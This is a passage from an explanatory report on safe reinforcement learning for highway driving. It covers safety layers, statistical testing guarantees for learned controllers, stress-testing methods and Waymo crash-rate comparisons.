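| Trained with layer | 29.27% | 47.74% | 4.49% | 35.33% |
| Trained with layer and correction penalty | 4.33% | 89.95% | 0.77% | 81.75% |

With the penalty, the agent was about as safe with its layer removed as one that had never had a layer. That is a large improvement, though a collision rate of 4% is still far too high for real roads. With the layer in place, the penalty lowered the goal-reaching rate by 5 points on highD but raised it by almost 14 points in SUMO. Wang doesn't explain why the effect differed. Perhaps an agent that needs constant correction from its layer does well only in the traffic it trained on.

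Another remedy is to train the agent in simulation without a safety layer and add the layer before the agent drives on a real road. In the 2020 study, this gave the same 87% goal-reaching rate as the best agent trained with a layer. It also avoids most of the extra computing time in training. It doesn't work for an agent that has to learn in a real car, because that agent needs protection from the start.

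### Planning two seconds ahead

Wang and Althoff replaced Wang's barrier method, which checks one command at a time, with a layer that checks a whole trajectory. Their agent proposes two seconds of commands, and the layer uses Pek and colleagues' online verification to find the safe trajectory closest to the proposed one.

The experiment compared the two methods by giving both random commands. As the barrier method's planning horizon increased from 0.04 s to 4 s, its share of unsafe runs rose. The barrier method assumes that the cars ahead will brake as hard as they can in their own lanes, which covers the worst case for an instant but doesn't account for a car that changes lanes a second later. The newer method caused no unsafe runs at any horizon.

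In training, the agent with the new layer never caused a collision or left the road, and it learned faster than an agent without one. Wang and Althoff conclude that their layer does not impair performance. They support this with learning curves from training but give no table of test results like the ones above, so we can't take a precise figure for the layer's effect on performance from their study.

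They also had to remove the hardest cases before training. These were the 16.5% of their 2,816 scenarios in which the layer could find no safe way to continue from the human driver's starting position and speed. Some of these starts may have been safe in reality, because the layer uses a simplified set of safe states. But real traffic would contain such situations too.

With the safety layer active, the baseline of random commands reached the goal in 24% of all scenarios. Part of any safe agent's success rate therefore comes from the layer and the traffic rather than from learning.

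The prototype was too slow to use in a car. It was meant to replan every 400 ms, but one pass through the layer took 473 ms on average. Wang and Althoff expect to shorten this time by moving all the calculations into a faster programming language.

### Low collision counts without a proof

The three planners by Krasowski, Wang and Althoff; by Wang; and by Wang and Althoff are all proven legally safe as long as the model is right. Wang and Althoff classify the barrier method's guarantee as covering a single time step. Several other systems whose papers have "safe" in the title provide less assurance of safety.

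*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Control Barrier Functions for Ramp Merging* (Udatha, Lyu and Dolan, 2022) allows for uncertainty about how each car will move. The method assumes the errors are normally distributed and requires the barrier condition to hold with at least 99% probability. This requirement becomes an ordinary constraint with an extra margin of 2.33 standard deviations.

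The 99% figure is weaker than it looks because it applies to a single time step of 0.01 s, and a merge takes hundreds of steps. During training, the constraint also limits only the agent's average command, so an individual command can violate it. The method was tested in example runs with one other car, which drove at 20 to 40 km/h and did not react to the merging car. The merging car kept the required 8 m distance in the runs shown, but the paper reports no collision rate and says the result cannot be guaranteed outside the training conditions. The follow-up, *Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistically Safe Control Barrier Functions for Ramp Merging* (Udatha, Lyu and Dolan, 2023), added tests on two more sets of recorded traffic.

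More recent systems have stronger learners but no stronger guarantees. *LA-RL* (Shu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses a large language model as the agent. It reads a written description of the traffic and chooses whether to change lanes, and a planner with barrier conditions then computes the motion. The subtitle mentions "Safety Guarantees", but the safety layer includes slack, which keeps the calculation solvable by allowing a constraint to be violated. If that constraint is a safety constraint, the guarantee no longer holds. Shu and colleagues report a 100% success rate only in light traffic, where progress and safety rarely conflict.

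*Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving* (June 2026) reports the most detailed recent test results. Its agent consists of up to 11 neural networks, called experts. One expert chooses whether to speed up, slow down, hold speed or change lane. If its choice fails a safe-distance check, an expert trained without that action chooses from the other three, and so on until an action passes. This is close to action masking, except that separate experts learn what to do when the preferred action is unavailable.

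| Simulated traffic | No collision | Completed merge or exit |
|---|---|---|
| Two lanes, normal | 100% | – |
| Merging, normal | 100% | 89.8% |
| Exiting, normal | 100% | 80.2% |
| More than two lanes, normal | 100% | – |
| Two lanes, adversarial | 92.9% | – |
| Merging, adversarial | 95.4% | 94.2% |
| Exiting, adversarial | 92.7% | 81.5% |
| More than two lanes, adversarial | 86.6% | – |

In the adversarial tests, nearby cars sometimes forced their way into the ego vehicle's lane. No method can prevent every such crash, but a collision rate of 13.4% on the wider road is high. It also shows that perfect scores in normal traffic are weak evidence of performance in other conditions. Those scores carry some statistical uncertainty too, because the number of tests was finite.

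The study provides no formal proof, and its safety check has a gap. If the car is too close to the vehicles in front and behind and cannot change lanes, the check labels holding speed as the safe action. In that situation, Krasowski, Wang and Althoff's planner would switch to a verified cruise control.

The speeds are also far below those of a real highway. The ego vehicle's top speed was 36 km/h, and the surrounding cars started at around 20 km/h. Stopping from 120 km/h takes about 11 times the distance of stopping from 36 km/h, so these results may not hold at normal speeds.

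The study can't show how much performance is lost to safety either, because its agent without safety rules crashed in more than 90% of the normal two-lane tests and is therefore a poor baseline. Its comparison of two agents with safety rules is more useful. An agent modelled on Mirchevska and colleagues' method, which tries its preferred actions in order until one passes the safety check, avoided collisions in 99.7% of the normal exit tests but reached the exit in only 42.3%. The agent with 11 experts avoided collisions in all of them and reached the exit in 80.2%. The two agents also differ in their rewards and in how they represent the road, so the experts may not account for the whole improvement. Still, one agent reached the exit nearly twice as often as the other with almost the same collision rate, so much of the performance loss that seems to come from safety may instead come from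 poor learning.

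## How does the three-step method obtain a probabilistic guarantee?

The highway planners with a worst-case proof rely on a model of what other drivers may do, and the systems without a proof can point only to low collision counts. Krasowski and colleagues also rely on test runs, but they set up the tests so that a clean record supports a precise claim about future runs. Their method has three steps:

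1. Run the safe controller many times with small random changes to its commands, and record the lowest robustness value.
2. Train an agent that may change the safe controller's commands, but only within the same limits as the random changes.
3. Run the trained agent many times without random changes, and record the lowest robustness value again.

The expansion set $\mathcal{E}$ contains all the changes that the method allows. In step one the system moves according to

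$$x_{k+1} = f(x_k,\ \mathbf{u}(x_k) + \xi_k),$$

where the program draws a new change $\xi_k$ from $\mathcal{E}$ at every time step, with all values equally likely. In step two the agent chooses the change itself. If the safe controller commands 0.1 m/s and the set allows changes of ±0.002 m/s, the agent can choose any speed from 0.098 to 0.102 m/s.

### From the worst run to a guarantee

Let $\rho_N^*$ be the lowest robustness value in $N$ runs and $\rho_{\text{new}}$ the value of a future run. For any $\epsilon$ between 0 and 1,

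$$\mathbb{P}^N\big[\ \mathbb{P}(\rho_{\text{new}} \geq \rho_N^*) \geq 1 - \epsilon\ \big] \geq 1 - (1 - \epsilon)^N.$$

The inner probability is the chance that a future run does at least as well as the worst recorded run, and it is at least $1-\epsilon$. The outer probability is the confidence that this bound holds. *Artificial-reference tracking MPC with probabilistically validated performance on industrial embedded systems* (Gracia, Krupa and colleagues, 2025) explains that the outer probability accounts for the risk that the recorded runs were not representative.

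The proof is short:

1. Let $t$ be the largest value such that a run scores below $t$ with probability at most $\epsilon$.
2. If at least one of the $N$ runs scores $t$ or less, then $\rho_N^*$ is also $t$ or less. A new run scores below $\rho_N^*$ with probability at most $\epsilon$, so the inner statement is true.
3. The inner statement can therefore be false only if all $N$ runs score above $t$. A single run does this with probability at most $1-\epsilon$, since otherwise $t$ could have been larger.
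4. The runs are independent, so all $N$ of them score above $t$ with probability at most $(1-\epsilon)^N$.

With $N = 50$ and $\epsilon = 0.05$, this last probability is $0.95^{50} = 0.077$, so the confidence is 92.3%, as Krasowski and colleagues report.

If $\rho_N^*$ is zero or more, every run that violates the specification scores below $\rho_N^*$, so the bound also limits the probability of a violation to $\epsilon$. Akella, Ahmadi and Ames (2022) proved both results in *A Scenario Approach to Risk-Aware Safety-Critical System Verification*. They tested the bound 360 times on samples from known distributions, and it held every time. This is only a mild check, because more than one failure was unlikely even in theory.

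The confidence depends only on $N$ and $\epsilon$, as *Verifiable Learned Behaviors via Motion Primitive Composition* (2023) points out for learned robot behaviours. The number of cars on the road and the size of the agent's neural network make no difference. The number of runs makes a large one. *Bayesian Deployment Approval for Learned Landing Controllers under Finite Rollout Validation* (2026) gives the example of 10 safe landings out of 10 and 200 out of 200, which have the same success rate but justify very different levels of confidence:

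| Runs, all safe | Confidence that violations are at most 10% | At most 5% | At most 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 65.1% | 40.1% | 9.6% |
| 50 | 99.5% | 92.3% | 39.5% |
| 200 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 86.6% |

*Sample-Based Bounds for Coherent Risk Measures* (Akella, Dixit and colleagues, 2022) shows that a tester needs at least $\ln(1-\gamma)/\ln(1-\epsilon)$ runs to reach a confidence $\gamma$. With nine more runs, Krasowski and colleagues could have claimed 95% confidence.

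A single violation makes the test fail, but the runs can still be used to bound the failure probability. *CORE-RL* (2026) estimates a learned policy's failure probability with an exact binomial interval, which also works when some runs fail. With this type of calculation, one violation in 50 runs would give an upper limit of about 8% on that probability at 92.3% confidence.

### The evasion task

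Krasowski and colleagues tested the method on the Robotarium, a laboratory with small mobile robots that researchers can operate remotely, and in its simulator. A robot has to drive to a goal while an obstacle moves through the area without reacting to the robot. The controller sets the robot's speed and turning rate.

The safety specification has the form

$$G\big((\text{obstacle ahead} \wedge d_{\min} \leq 0.4\text{ m}) \Rightarrow \text{evade}\big),$$

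where $\Rightarrow$ means "implies". The distance $d_{\min}$ is the smallest gap between robot and obstacle over the next second if both keep their current heading and speed. To evade, the robot has to turn left or right, depending on the positions and headings, until it faces at right angles to the line from its start to the goal. It may then drive straight on. Krasowski and colleagues compare this to a car that has to overtake in a particular lane.

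The formula has no condition on collisions, so a robot that turned to the correct side and still hit the obstacle would satisfy it. The guarantee therefore covers whether the robot follows the evasion rule, and how well this prevents collisions depends on how good that rule is.

A run that violates the rule has a robustness value of −1. Any other run scores

$$\rho = \max\left(1 - \frac{d_{\text{end}}}{d_{\text{start}}},\ 0\right) + \left(1 - \frac{K}{300}\right),$$

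where $d_{\text{start}}$ and $d_{\text{end}}$ are the distances to the goal at the start and end of the run, and $K$ is the number of time steps, at most 300. The published formula also sums this expression over all $K$ steps, but the reported values only make sense without the sum. A robot that reaches the goal in 150 steps scores 1.5. One that runs out of time after covering a quarter of the distance scores 0.25, and one that gets no closer at all scores 0 and still counts as safe.

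The safe controller was fairly easy to build. One part chooses waypoints, either along the direct path or away from the obstacle, and another steers towards them.

### Enlarging the expansion set

A larger expansion set gives the agent more room to improve on the safe controller. Krasowski and colleagues propose a simple search for one:

1. Test a small starting set with $N$ runs. If any run violates the specification, the designer has to supply a smaller set.
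2. Widen each range by a fixed multiple of its starting width, and test the new set with $N$ runs.
3. Repeat step 2 until a test fails, then return the last set that passed.

They began with ranges of ±0.0002 m/s and ±0.005 rad/s. Each enlargement added 10 times the starting width to the m/s range and one starting width to the rad/s range. The first enlargement gives ±0.0022 m/s and ±0.01 rad/s, which matches their final set of ±0.002 m/s and ±0.01 rad/s, apparently after rounding. The second gives ±0.0042 m/s and ±0.015 rad/s, and presumably failed.

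This may be because the safety rule lets the robot turn back at no more than 0.01 rad/s once it has completed its evasive turn. If the safe controller is driving straight at that point, random changes of up to ±0.015 rad/s will break this limit in about one step out of six. The size of the expansion set would then reflect this limit and reveal little about how much disturbance the robot can handle without getting too close to the obstacle.

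The search may not return the largest set that is safe enough. It widens both ranges together, so it stops when either is too wide, even if the other could still grow. It can also stop too early by chance. If 1% of runs violate the rule, well within the 5% limit, a 50-run test still fails about 40% of the time.

### Does repeated testing weaken the confidence?

Each 50-run test has up to a 7.7% chance of passing a set that leads to violations in more than 5% of runs. Someone who tests many sets and keeps one that passes is more likely to make this mistake. If each test has error probability $\delta$, the chance of at least one error in $m$ independent tests is $1-(1-\delta)^m$, as *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) explains. With $\delta = 0.077$, this is 21% for three tests and 55% for ten.

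The expansion-set search avoids this problem because it tests the sets in a fixed order and stops at the first failure. *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) shows that this procedure, called fixed sequence testing, needs no correction. A set is unsafe if it leads to too many violations. The search can return an unsafe set only if the first unsafe set in the sequence passes its test, which happens with probability at most 7.7%. Later tests add no risk, because the search reaches them only after it has made this error. The 92.3% confidence therefore holds however many times the search enlarges the set.

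This argument holds only if the designer fixes the starting set and the growth rates in advance. It no longer applies if the designer responds to a failed test by repeating it or by trying smaller starting sets until one passes. A simple remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error by the number of tests. Gracia and colleagues use it when they choose one of several controllers for a simulated chemical reactor. To run ten tests with a combined error of 7.7%, the designer needs 95 runs per test instead of 50. *Trajectory Planning for Safe Dual Control with Active Exploration* (2026) uses the slightly less strict Šidák correction for independent tests, which also requires 95 runs per test in this example.

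The fresh test in step three makes most of these corrections unnecessary because the agent no longer changes and the 50 new runs were not used in the search or the training. An agent that violates the rule in more than 5% of runs therefore has less than a 7.7% chance of passing, regardless of errors in the earlier steps. A mistake in step one may waste a training run, but it doesn't weaken the final guarantee.

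Engineers can still undermine step three by retraining after every failure until some agent passes. Krasowski and colleagues trained agents with five different random seeds. The stated confidence holds if they chose which agent to test by its reward, but testing all five and keeping one that passed would have required a correction.

Fresh runs are much harder to collect on real machines than in a simulator. *Pick-to-Learn for Systems and Control* (2025) describes how to certify a controller with the same data used to build it. The algorithm designs a controller from a few recorded cases and checks it on the rest. If any fail, it adds one more case to the design set and repeats the process until none do. The final guarantee depends on which cases the algorithm used for the design.

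### Random changes and learned changes

Even a very large number of runs in step one would not show that the trained agent is safe, because random changes mostly cancel out over time, whereas an agent can push in the same direction at every step.

Suppose the expansion set for a car allows ±0.5 m/s² of extra acceleration, with a new value every 0.1 s. After ten seconds, an agent that always adds 0.5 m/s² will be 5 m/s faster and 25 m further forward. If the extra acceleration is random instead, the standard deviation of the car's shift in position over the same time is about 1.7 m. A 25 m shift is 15 standard deviations, so no realistic number of random runs would produce it.

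This calculation ignores the safe controller's reactions. A good controller would brake as the gap closed and cancel part of the push. But step one tests the controller only on small shifts, which shows little about how it responds to a steady push.

The same thing happens on a smaller scale with the robot. A constant extra turning rate of 0.01 rad/s would turn it by 5.7° over 300 steps, while random changes would typically turn it by about 0.2°.

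This matters even if the agent doesn't seek out danger, because its reward favours progress, and on a highway the quickest way to make progress is often to drive closer to the car ahead. In the robot experiment, the agent's changes grew during training until most were near the edge of the expansion set.

Krasowski and colleagues expect the result of step one to carry over to the agent in most cases, but they acknowledge that the agent needs its own test. In their experiment, the agent and the randomly disturbed controller had similar distributions of robustness values, and they conclude that step one predicted the agent's behaviour well. This is reasonable for this task, but changes this small could hardly have made the distributions very different. A set of changes wide enough for a car to overtake would test the prediction much harder.

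For the same reason, the method gives no guarantee during training. The agent's changes are close to random at first, so step one describes its early behaviour fairly well, but it becomes less accurate as the agent learns. The lack of a guarantee is harmless in a simulator, but an agent that learned in a real car would still need a safety layer.

### How much did the agent improve?

Krasowski and colleagues trained the agent for one million steps with proximal policy optimization, the algorithm used in the 2020 highway study. The reward measures only the agent's progress relative to the safe controller. It rose above zero after about 50,000 steps, so from then on the agent progressed faster than the controller.

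| | Safe controller with random changes | Safe controller alone | Trained agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest value in 50 runs | 0.276 | 0.276 | 0.221 |
| Mean value | – | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Standard deviation | – | 0.35 | 0.32 |

The lowest values are all above zero, so all three versions pass. Krasowski and colleagues can therefore be 92.3% confident that the agent obeys the evasion rule in at least 95% of simulated runs. They could probably have claimed more, because they plotted 200 runs for each version. If none of the agent's 200 runs broke the rule, they could be equally confident that it obeys the rule in at least 98.7% of simulated runs.

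The evidence for better performance is much weaker. The mean rose by 0.02, which is equivalent to reaching the goal six steps, or 0.2 s, sooner. With 200 independent runs per controller and the standard deviations in the table, the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.35^2 + 0.32^2}{200}} \approx 0.034,$$

so the improvement is smaller than the statistical uncertainty. About 2,250 runs per controller would be needed before a difference of 0.02 stood out at two standard errors. Starting both controllers from the same states and comparing them run by run could reduce this number considerably.

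The gain is small, as expected with such a small expansion set. An extra 0.002 m/s adds only 2 cm over 300 steps, although better steering might contribute a little more. The training reward suggests that the agent learned something useful, but the test results don't show a practical benefit.

The agent's minimum score of 0.221 and the safe controller's 0.276 differ only because of progress towards the goal. Both runs obeyed the rule, so the agent's lower minimum doesn't show that it is less safe. The minimum of 50 runs also varies a lot by chance. Krasowski and colleagues show example runs on real robots in which the agent scored 0.114 and the safe controller 0.089. Both scores are below the corresponding minimum in the table, and this time the agent's is higher. This doesn't contradict the bound, which allows up to 5% of runs to score below the recorded minimum even when the simulator is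 accurate.

In the robot trials, the program ran in real time without being optimized for speed, because the robot only has to evaluate the safe controller and a small neural network. It doesn't have to predict whether each action is safe, a calculation that made Wang and Althoff's highway layer too slow for use in a car.

The guarantee doesn't limit how bad the remaining violations may be. In this experiment, a robot that briefly turns slightly too fast in the wrong direction gets the same −1 as one that drives straight at the obstacle. The method of Akella and colleagues could also bound the average of the worst runs if the robustness value measured severity and the designer knew its lowest possible value.

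### What the method assumes

The designer has to supply a controller that stays safe under the random changes of step one. Krasowski and colleagues suggest formal synthesis, or imitation learning, in which a program learns to copy an expert. The verified cruise control of Althoff and colleagues is an obvious candidate for a highway, but its proof covers only commands that have passed its safety check. If the check approves braking at 1 m/s² and the agent then reduces this to 0.5 m/s², the car carries out an unverified command. The designer would give up a worst-case proof for a probabilistic guarantee, and would need a clear gain in performance to justify it.

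The recorded runs must also be independent draws from a fixed distribution, and future runs must come from the same one. Krasowski and colleagues make every starting state equally likely. The proof works for any distribution, but the resulting probability applies only to the one sampled. Suppose dense traffic makes up 1% of the sampled starting states and 30% of a commuter's trips. A controller that fails whenever traffic is dense would have a violation rate of 1% in the tests and 30% on the road.

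On a highway, uniform sampling would also produce some states in which no controller could avoid a crash, such as approaching a stationary truck at 120 km/h from 5 m away. The designer would have to exclude these states first, and the guarantee would then not cover them. Independent samples are also difficult to obtain from recorded traffic, because scenarios from the same few minutes share the same drivers and congestion.

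The simulator must also represent the real system. The 50 test runs used a simple model of the robot's motion, so the 95% figure applies to that model. The trials on real robots show that the agent can work outside the simulator, but they do not extend the guarantee to real robots. For a car, the simulator would also have to reproduce how other drivers react.

Finally, the method assumes that behaviour does not change over time, but tyres wear, seasons change and drivers may adapt to automated cars. *Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values* (2026) proposes certificates that lapse when the risk may have grown too much. For example, a designer who can accept a 5% risk might certify the controller at 3%, and stop relying on the certificate once the risk could have risen by more than two percentage points. New tests run in parallel on recent observations,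 so a newer certificate may be ready when the old one lapses. The certificates still require a known limit on how quickly the risk can grow, which would be hard to establish for human drivers.

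## How much testing would a highway guarantee need?

Krasowski and colleagues' guarantee allows one unsafe run in twenty. Their runs last at most 300 steps of 0.033 s, or about ten seconds, so an hour of operation contains 360 of them. If every run failed independently with probability 0.05, the chance of an hour without a failure would be

$$0.95^{360} \approx 10^{-8},$$

or about one in a hundred million. A failure would become more likely than not within two and a half minutes.

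That is the worst rate the guarantee permits, and the robot may do far better. A failure is a breach of the evasion rule, not necessarily a collision. But a car with the same guarantee for keeping a safe distance could still get too close 18 times an hour on average.

On a real road, failures would probably cluster in dense traffic, so we can't assume that runs fail independently. Without that assumption, we can only bound the total risk by adding up the risks of the separate runs. Twenty ten-second runs at 5% each add up to 100%, so after 200 seconds the guarantee no longer rules out a 100% chance of failure. Even this sum assumes that each run starts in a state drawn in the same way as the test starts, but in practice each one starts where the last one ended.

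### How many runs a stricter bound takes

With $\beta$ for the accepted chance of certifying a controller that fails too often, the earlier formula for the number of failure-free runs becomes

$$N \geq \frac{\ln \beta}{\ln(1-\epsilon)}.$$

Suppose a highway scenario lasts 40 s and its failure probability must be at most one in a million. Showing this with 99% confidence ($\epsilon = 10^{-6}$, $\beta = 0.01$) requires about 4.6 million runs without a failure. That is about 51,000 hours of driving, or 6.1 million km at 120 km/h. It would take one car almost six years of non-stop driving, or a hundred cars three weeks.

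For small $\epsilon$, the formula is close to $-\ln(\beta)/\epsilon$, so the length of a scenario hardly affects the required distance. To show with 95% confidence that failures occur at most once per $X$ km, a car has to drive about $3X$ km without a failure. For 99% confidence, it has to drive about $4.6X$ km.

Human crash rates suggest a possible value for $X$. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, publishes crash rates for human drivers in the same areas. Jacobs reports in *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* that the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body, found 4.06 police-reportable crashes per million miles among human drivers.

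| Type of crash, human drivers | Per million miles | Average distance between crashes | Crash-free distance needed, 95% | Crash-free distance needed, 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Police-reportable | 4.06 | 0.4 million km | 1.2 million km | 1.8 million km |
| Airbag opens in any vehicle | 1.61 | 1.0 million km | 3.0 million km | 4.6 million km |
| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 7.7 million km | 23 million km | 35 million km |

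Waymo's rates exclude freeways, where, as Jacobs notes, crashes are typically rarer per mile. A highway controller would therefore have to meet a stricter target than Waymo's rates, and would need more test miles to show that it does.

Even one failure in a million scenarios may be too many. That rate is one failure per 1.3 million km, so if every failure caused a serious injury, the car would be almost six times as dangerous as the human drivers in the table.

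A failure-free test is also hard to pass. A controller that fails in one scenario in a million has only a 1% chance of completing 4.6 million runs without a failure. To have a 90% chance, it must fail about 44 times less often than the target allows. A tester can decide in advance to allow one failure, but then needs about 6.6 million runs for the same confidence.

### What 900 clean runs show

Wang set aside 900 of her 3,000 highD scenarios for testing, and her safe agents caused no collisions in them. Treated purely as a sample, these runs show with 95% confidence that the collision probability is at most 0.33% per run, or one in 300. A full 40 s run at 120 km/h covers 1.33 km. The tests therefore do not rule out a rate of one collision per 400 km, which is about a thousand times the rate of police-reportable crashes for human drivers in the table.

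Even 400 km is generous, because the recorded stretches of road are only about 420 m long. If each run covers that distance, the collision rate could be as high as one per 126 km by the same calculation.

The runs are also not independent. Three thousand scenarios of 40 s add up to 33 hours, but highD contains only 16.5 hours of recordings, so scenarios must overlap in time if they run to full length. Because Wang split them into training and test sets at random, the agent may have encountered some of the test traffic during training. The 900 runs therefore provide less information than 900 runs in separate traffic would.

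Her safety layer rests on a proof, so none of this counts against it. But the collision count alone is very weak evidence that a controller is safe, and the same perfect score would give almost no reason to trust a controller without a proof.

### What a proof adds

If a proof rules out every collision while its assumptions hold, a collision can happen only when an assumption fails. The collision probability is then

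$$\mathbb{P}(\text{collision}) = \mathbb{P}(\text{assumption fails}) \times \mathbb{P}(\text{collision} \mid \text{assumption fails}).$$

Testers can measure the two factors separately, and both are much larger than their product, so they take less testing.

If other drivers break the assumptions once per 100,000 km, and one such violation in a hundred ends in a collision, there is one collision per 10 million km. To show directly, with 99% confidence, that the collision rate is no higher than this, a car would have to drive 46 million km without a collision. With the proof, the two rates can be bounded separately. Bounding the chance that a violation ends in a collision takes 528 realistic violations without a collision, and bounding how often violations occur takes about 530,000 km of recorded traffic without a violation. Each bound has 99.5% confidence, so together they have at least 99%.

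The recorded traffic can come from ordinary human drivers, so collecting it is much cheaper than test driving. The amount needed still exceeds the roughly 45,000 km in the highD dataset.

The saving depends on how often the assumptions fail. Speeding is so common in highD that a proof that assumes nobody speeds would save nothing. Wang's assumptions of instant reactions and equal braking are also rarely true. Designers therefore have a statistical reason to weaken their assumptions, even though this makes the car more cautious.

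Traffic recordings also can't reveal software errors or sensors that miss a vehicle. These failures belong in the same formula, so engineers have to find their frequency another way.

### Making rare events common in the test

Most simulated driving is uneventful, which is why a plain test needs so many runs. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) cites a paper by Liu and Feng, who call this the "curse of rarity".

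Importance sampling makes dangerous events more frequent in the simulator, then corrects the estimated failure probability for the change. Suppose the car ahead brakes fully in one run out of 10,000, and the controller fails in 1% of those cases. The failure probability is $10^{-4} \times 10^{-2} = 10^{-6}$, so a million ordinary runs would produce about one failure.

Now let the simulator make the car ahead brake fully in half of all runs. This is 5,000 times too often, so each failure after full braking counts as only 1/5,000 of a failure. In 10,000 runs, about 5,000 contain full braking and about 50 of these fail. The estimate is

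$$\frac{50 \times \tfrac{1}{5000}}{10{,}000} = 10^{-6}.$$

With 50 failures, the estimate's typical error is about 14%. A plain test would need around 50 million runs to produce as many failures, so importance sampling is 5,000 times faster here.

The speed-up applies only to dangers that the tester has thought of. Suppose the controller also fails in one of every 100,000 runs without any full braking, perhaps because it misjudges a gap. The true failure probability is then eleven times as high. But only 5,000 of the test runs contain no full braking, so there is a 95% chance that none of them shows the fault. In that case, the tester would still report a failure probability of about one in a million.

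If a proof rules out failures in every run without full braking, the tester can safely concentrate on the runs with full braking. Without such a proof, the tester can conclude from the 5,000 runs without full braking, with 95% confidence, only that the hidden fault occurs in fewer than 0.06% of such runs, and this much weaker figure limits the whole guarantee.

Adaptive stress testing searches for failures instead of estimating how often they occur. A learning program controls the disturbances in the simulator, such as the movements of other cars. It receives a reward for making the tested controller fail, and a larger one if the disturbances are likely. The search produces a list of plausible ways to crash, which helps engineers repair the controller. If it finds no failures, it may simply have missed them.

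Such a search needs a signal that it is getting closer to a failure. Krasowski and colleagues describe a standard form of verification that looks for the lowest robustness value. Minimizing their own robustness value would work poorly, because the search would find slow runs rather than near misses.

Dense reinforcement learning, which Feng and colleagues presented in *Nature* in 2023, trains the surrounding vehicles to create dangerous situations. Ordinary learning algorithms do this poorly because almost every moment of normal driving is irrelevant to crashes. The method removes those moments from the training data and learns from the critical ones. Importance weights then convert the results into a crash rate for normal traffic.

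Without such weights, a stressful test cannot be used to estimate the crash rate on real roads. Converting the 13.4% collision rate of the agent with 11 experts into collisions per kilometre would require knowing how often real drivers force their way in as the simulated drivers did.

### When road traffic differs from the test

More runs cannot correct for testing in the wrong traffic, but a tester can sometimes limit the damage. For the commuter who meets dense traffic on 30% of trips when it made up only 1% of the tests, no kind of traffic is more than 30 times as common on the road as in the tests, so the failure probability on the road is at most 30 times the probability in the tests:

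$$\sum_i q_i f_i \ \leq\ r \sum_i p_i f_i \qquad \text{if } q_i \leq r\,p_i \text{ for every } i.$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of traffic type $i$ in the tests, $q_i$ is its share on the road, $f_i$ is the controller's failure probability in it, and $r$ is the largest ratio $q_i/p_i$. To guarantee at most one failure in a million on the road, the tester would need 30 times as many runs, or about 138 million.

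Testing dense and light traffic separately requires much less testing. About 5.3 million failure-free runs in each are enough to bound both failure probabilities at one in a million, with a combined confidence of 99%. The bound then holds for any mixture of the two, so it still applies if the commuter's route changes.

Another common bound adds the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event. In this example the distance is 0.29, so the bound would allow a failure in 29% of trips, however good the test results were. Even with a distance of 0.001, it would allow a failure rate a thousand times the target, so it is of little use for rare failures.

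Reweighting requires data on how much people drive in each kind of traffic. Waymo adjusts its human crash rates to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. Crash rates are also generally higher late at night, but Waymo can't adjust for time of day because its mileage data for human drivers are annual averages.

No ratio helps with a situation that the tests never include. Holt (2026), in *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*, reported that Waymo paused its freeway service in May 2026 after several cars had driven into sections closed for construction. *Waymo merges back onto Phoenix freeways after software fix* reported that some cars had failed to identify the construction zones, while others had pulled into them to avoid another hazard. At the time of the recall, federal data listed four incidents involving Waymo cars on or near freeways around Phoenix, but none involved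 construction, so the local crash record did not reveal the fault.

### Drivers, software and simulators

Other drivers may also behave differently around an automated car, and recordings of human traffic can't show this. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. Many involved serious mistakes by other drivers, and when the Waymo was at fault, it had almost always been too cautious. One Waymo stopped suddenly on a freeway near the Golden Gate Bridge, which would look harmless in a simulator whose drivers always brake in time.

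The sampling bound applies to one fixed controller, so every software update after approval that changes the driving requires a new test. Waymo updated its software before it returned to freeways in July 2026. Its published crash rates combine the miles of all versions to date, because splitting them into smaller groups would give less certain results. The combined rates are a reasonable measure of the fleet's record so far, but they don't bound the failure rate of the latest version. Waymo assesses each new version separately before release.

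Testing every version in a simulator is the obvious answer, but the simulator may be wrong. The failure probability on the road is at most

$$\mathbb{P}(\text{fails in simulator}) + \mathbb{P}(\text{passes in simulator but fails on road}).$$

Enough simulated runs can make the first term arbitrarily small. Bounding the second term, the rate at which the simulator misses real failures, requires real driving. If engineers drive 1,000 real scenarios, repeat each in the simulator and find no failure that it missed, they can be 95% confident only that it misses failures in at most 0.3% of scenarios. Lowering that bound to one in a million would take about three million real scenarios, about as many as testing the car directly on the road.

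A deliberately pessimistic simulator is better. Krasowski and colleagues suggest conformance checking, which compares a model with recordings of the real system, for choosing an expansion set. Engineers can use it to widen the model's range of behaviour until it includes everything they have recorded. A controller that passes in the widened model has a margin for error, although a real driver may still do something outside that range.

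### What fleet mileage shows so far

Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, with an 82% lower rate of injury crashes than human drivers in the same areas. The rate of crashes with a serious injury or worse was 95% lower, based on about three crashes, compared with about 58 expected for human drivers over the same distance. With so few crashes, the true rate could be almost three times the observed one, but that would still be far below the human rate.

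The result for injury crashes has been stable. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) cites an earlier comparison by Kusano and colleagues that found an 80% reduction over 7.1 million miles. Waymo's own researchers produced that comparison, so independent checks matter.

IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* compares the crash rates of driverless Waymos and human drivers. Companies have to report even minor contact, so the researchers first judged which of 736 reported crashes a human driver would probably have had to report to the police. Of the 22% that qualified, 64 crashes involved a driverless Waymo. Over about 50 million miles, that is 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% below the rate for human drivers.

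IIHS compared Waymo with the average driver, a benchmark that includes tired and drunk drivers. Insurance data allow a stricter comparison with drivers of new cars that have modern safety features. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a study covering 25.3 million miles in which Waymo had 86% fewer property-damage claims and 90% fewer injury claims than those drivers.

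These are good results for city streets. They carry over poorly to highways, as Waymo's figures for different types of injury crash show:

| Injury crashes | Expected for human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
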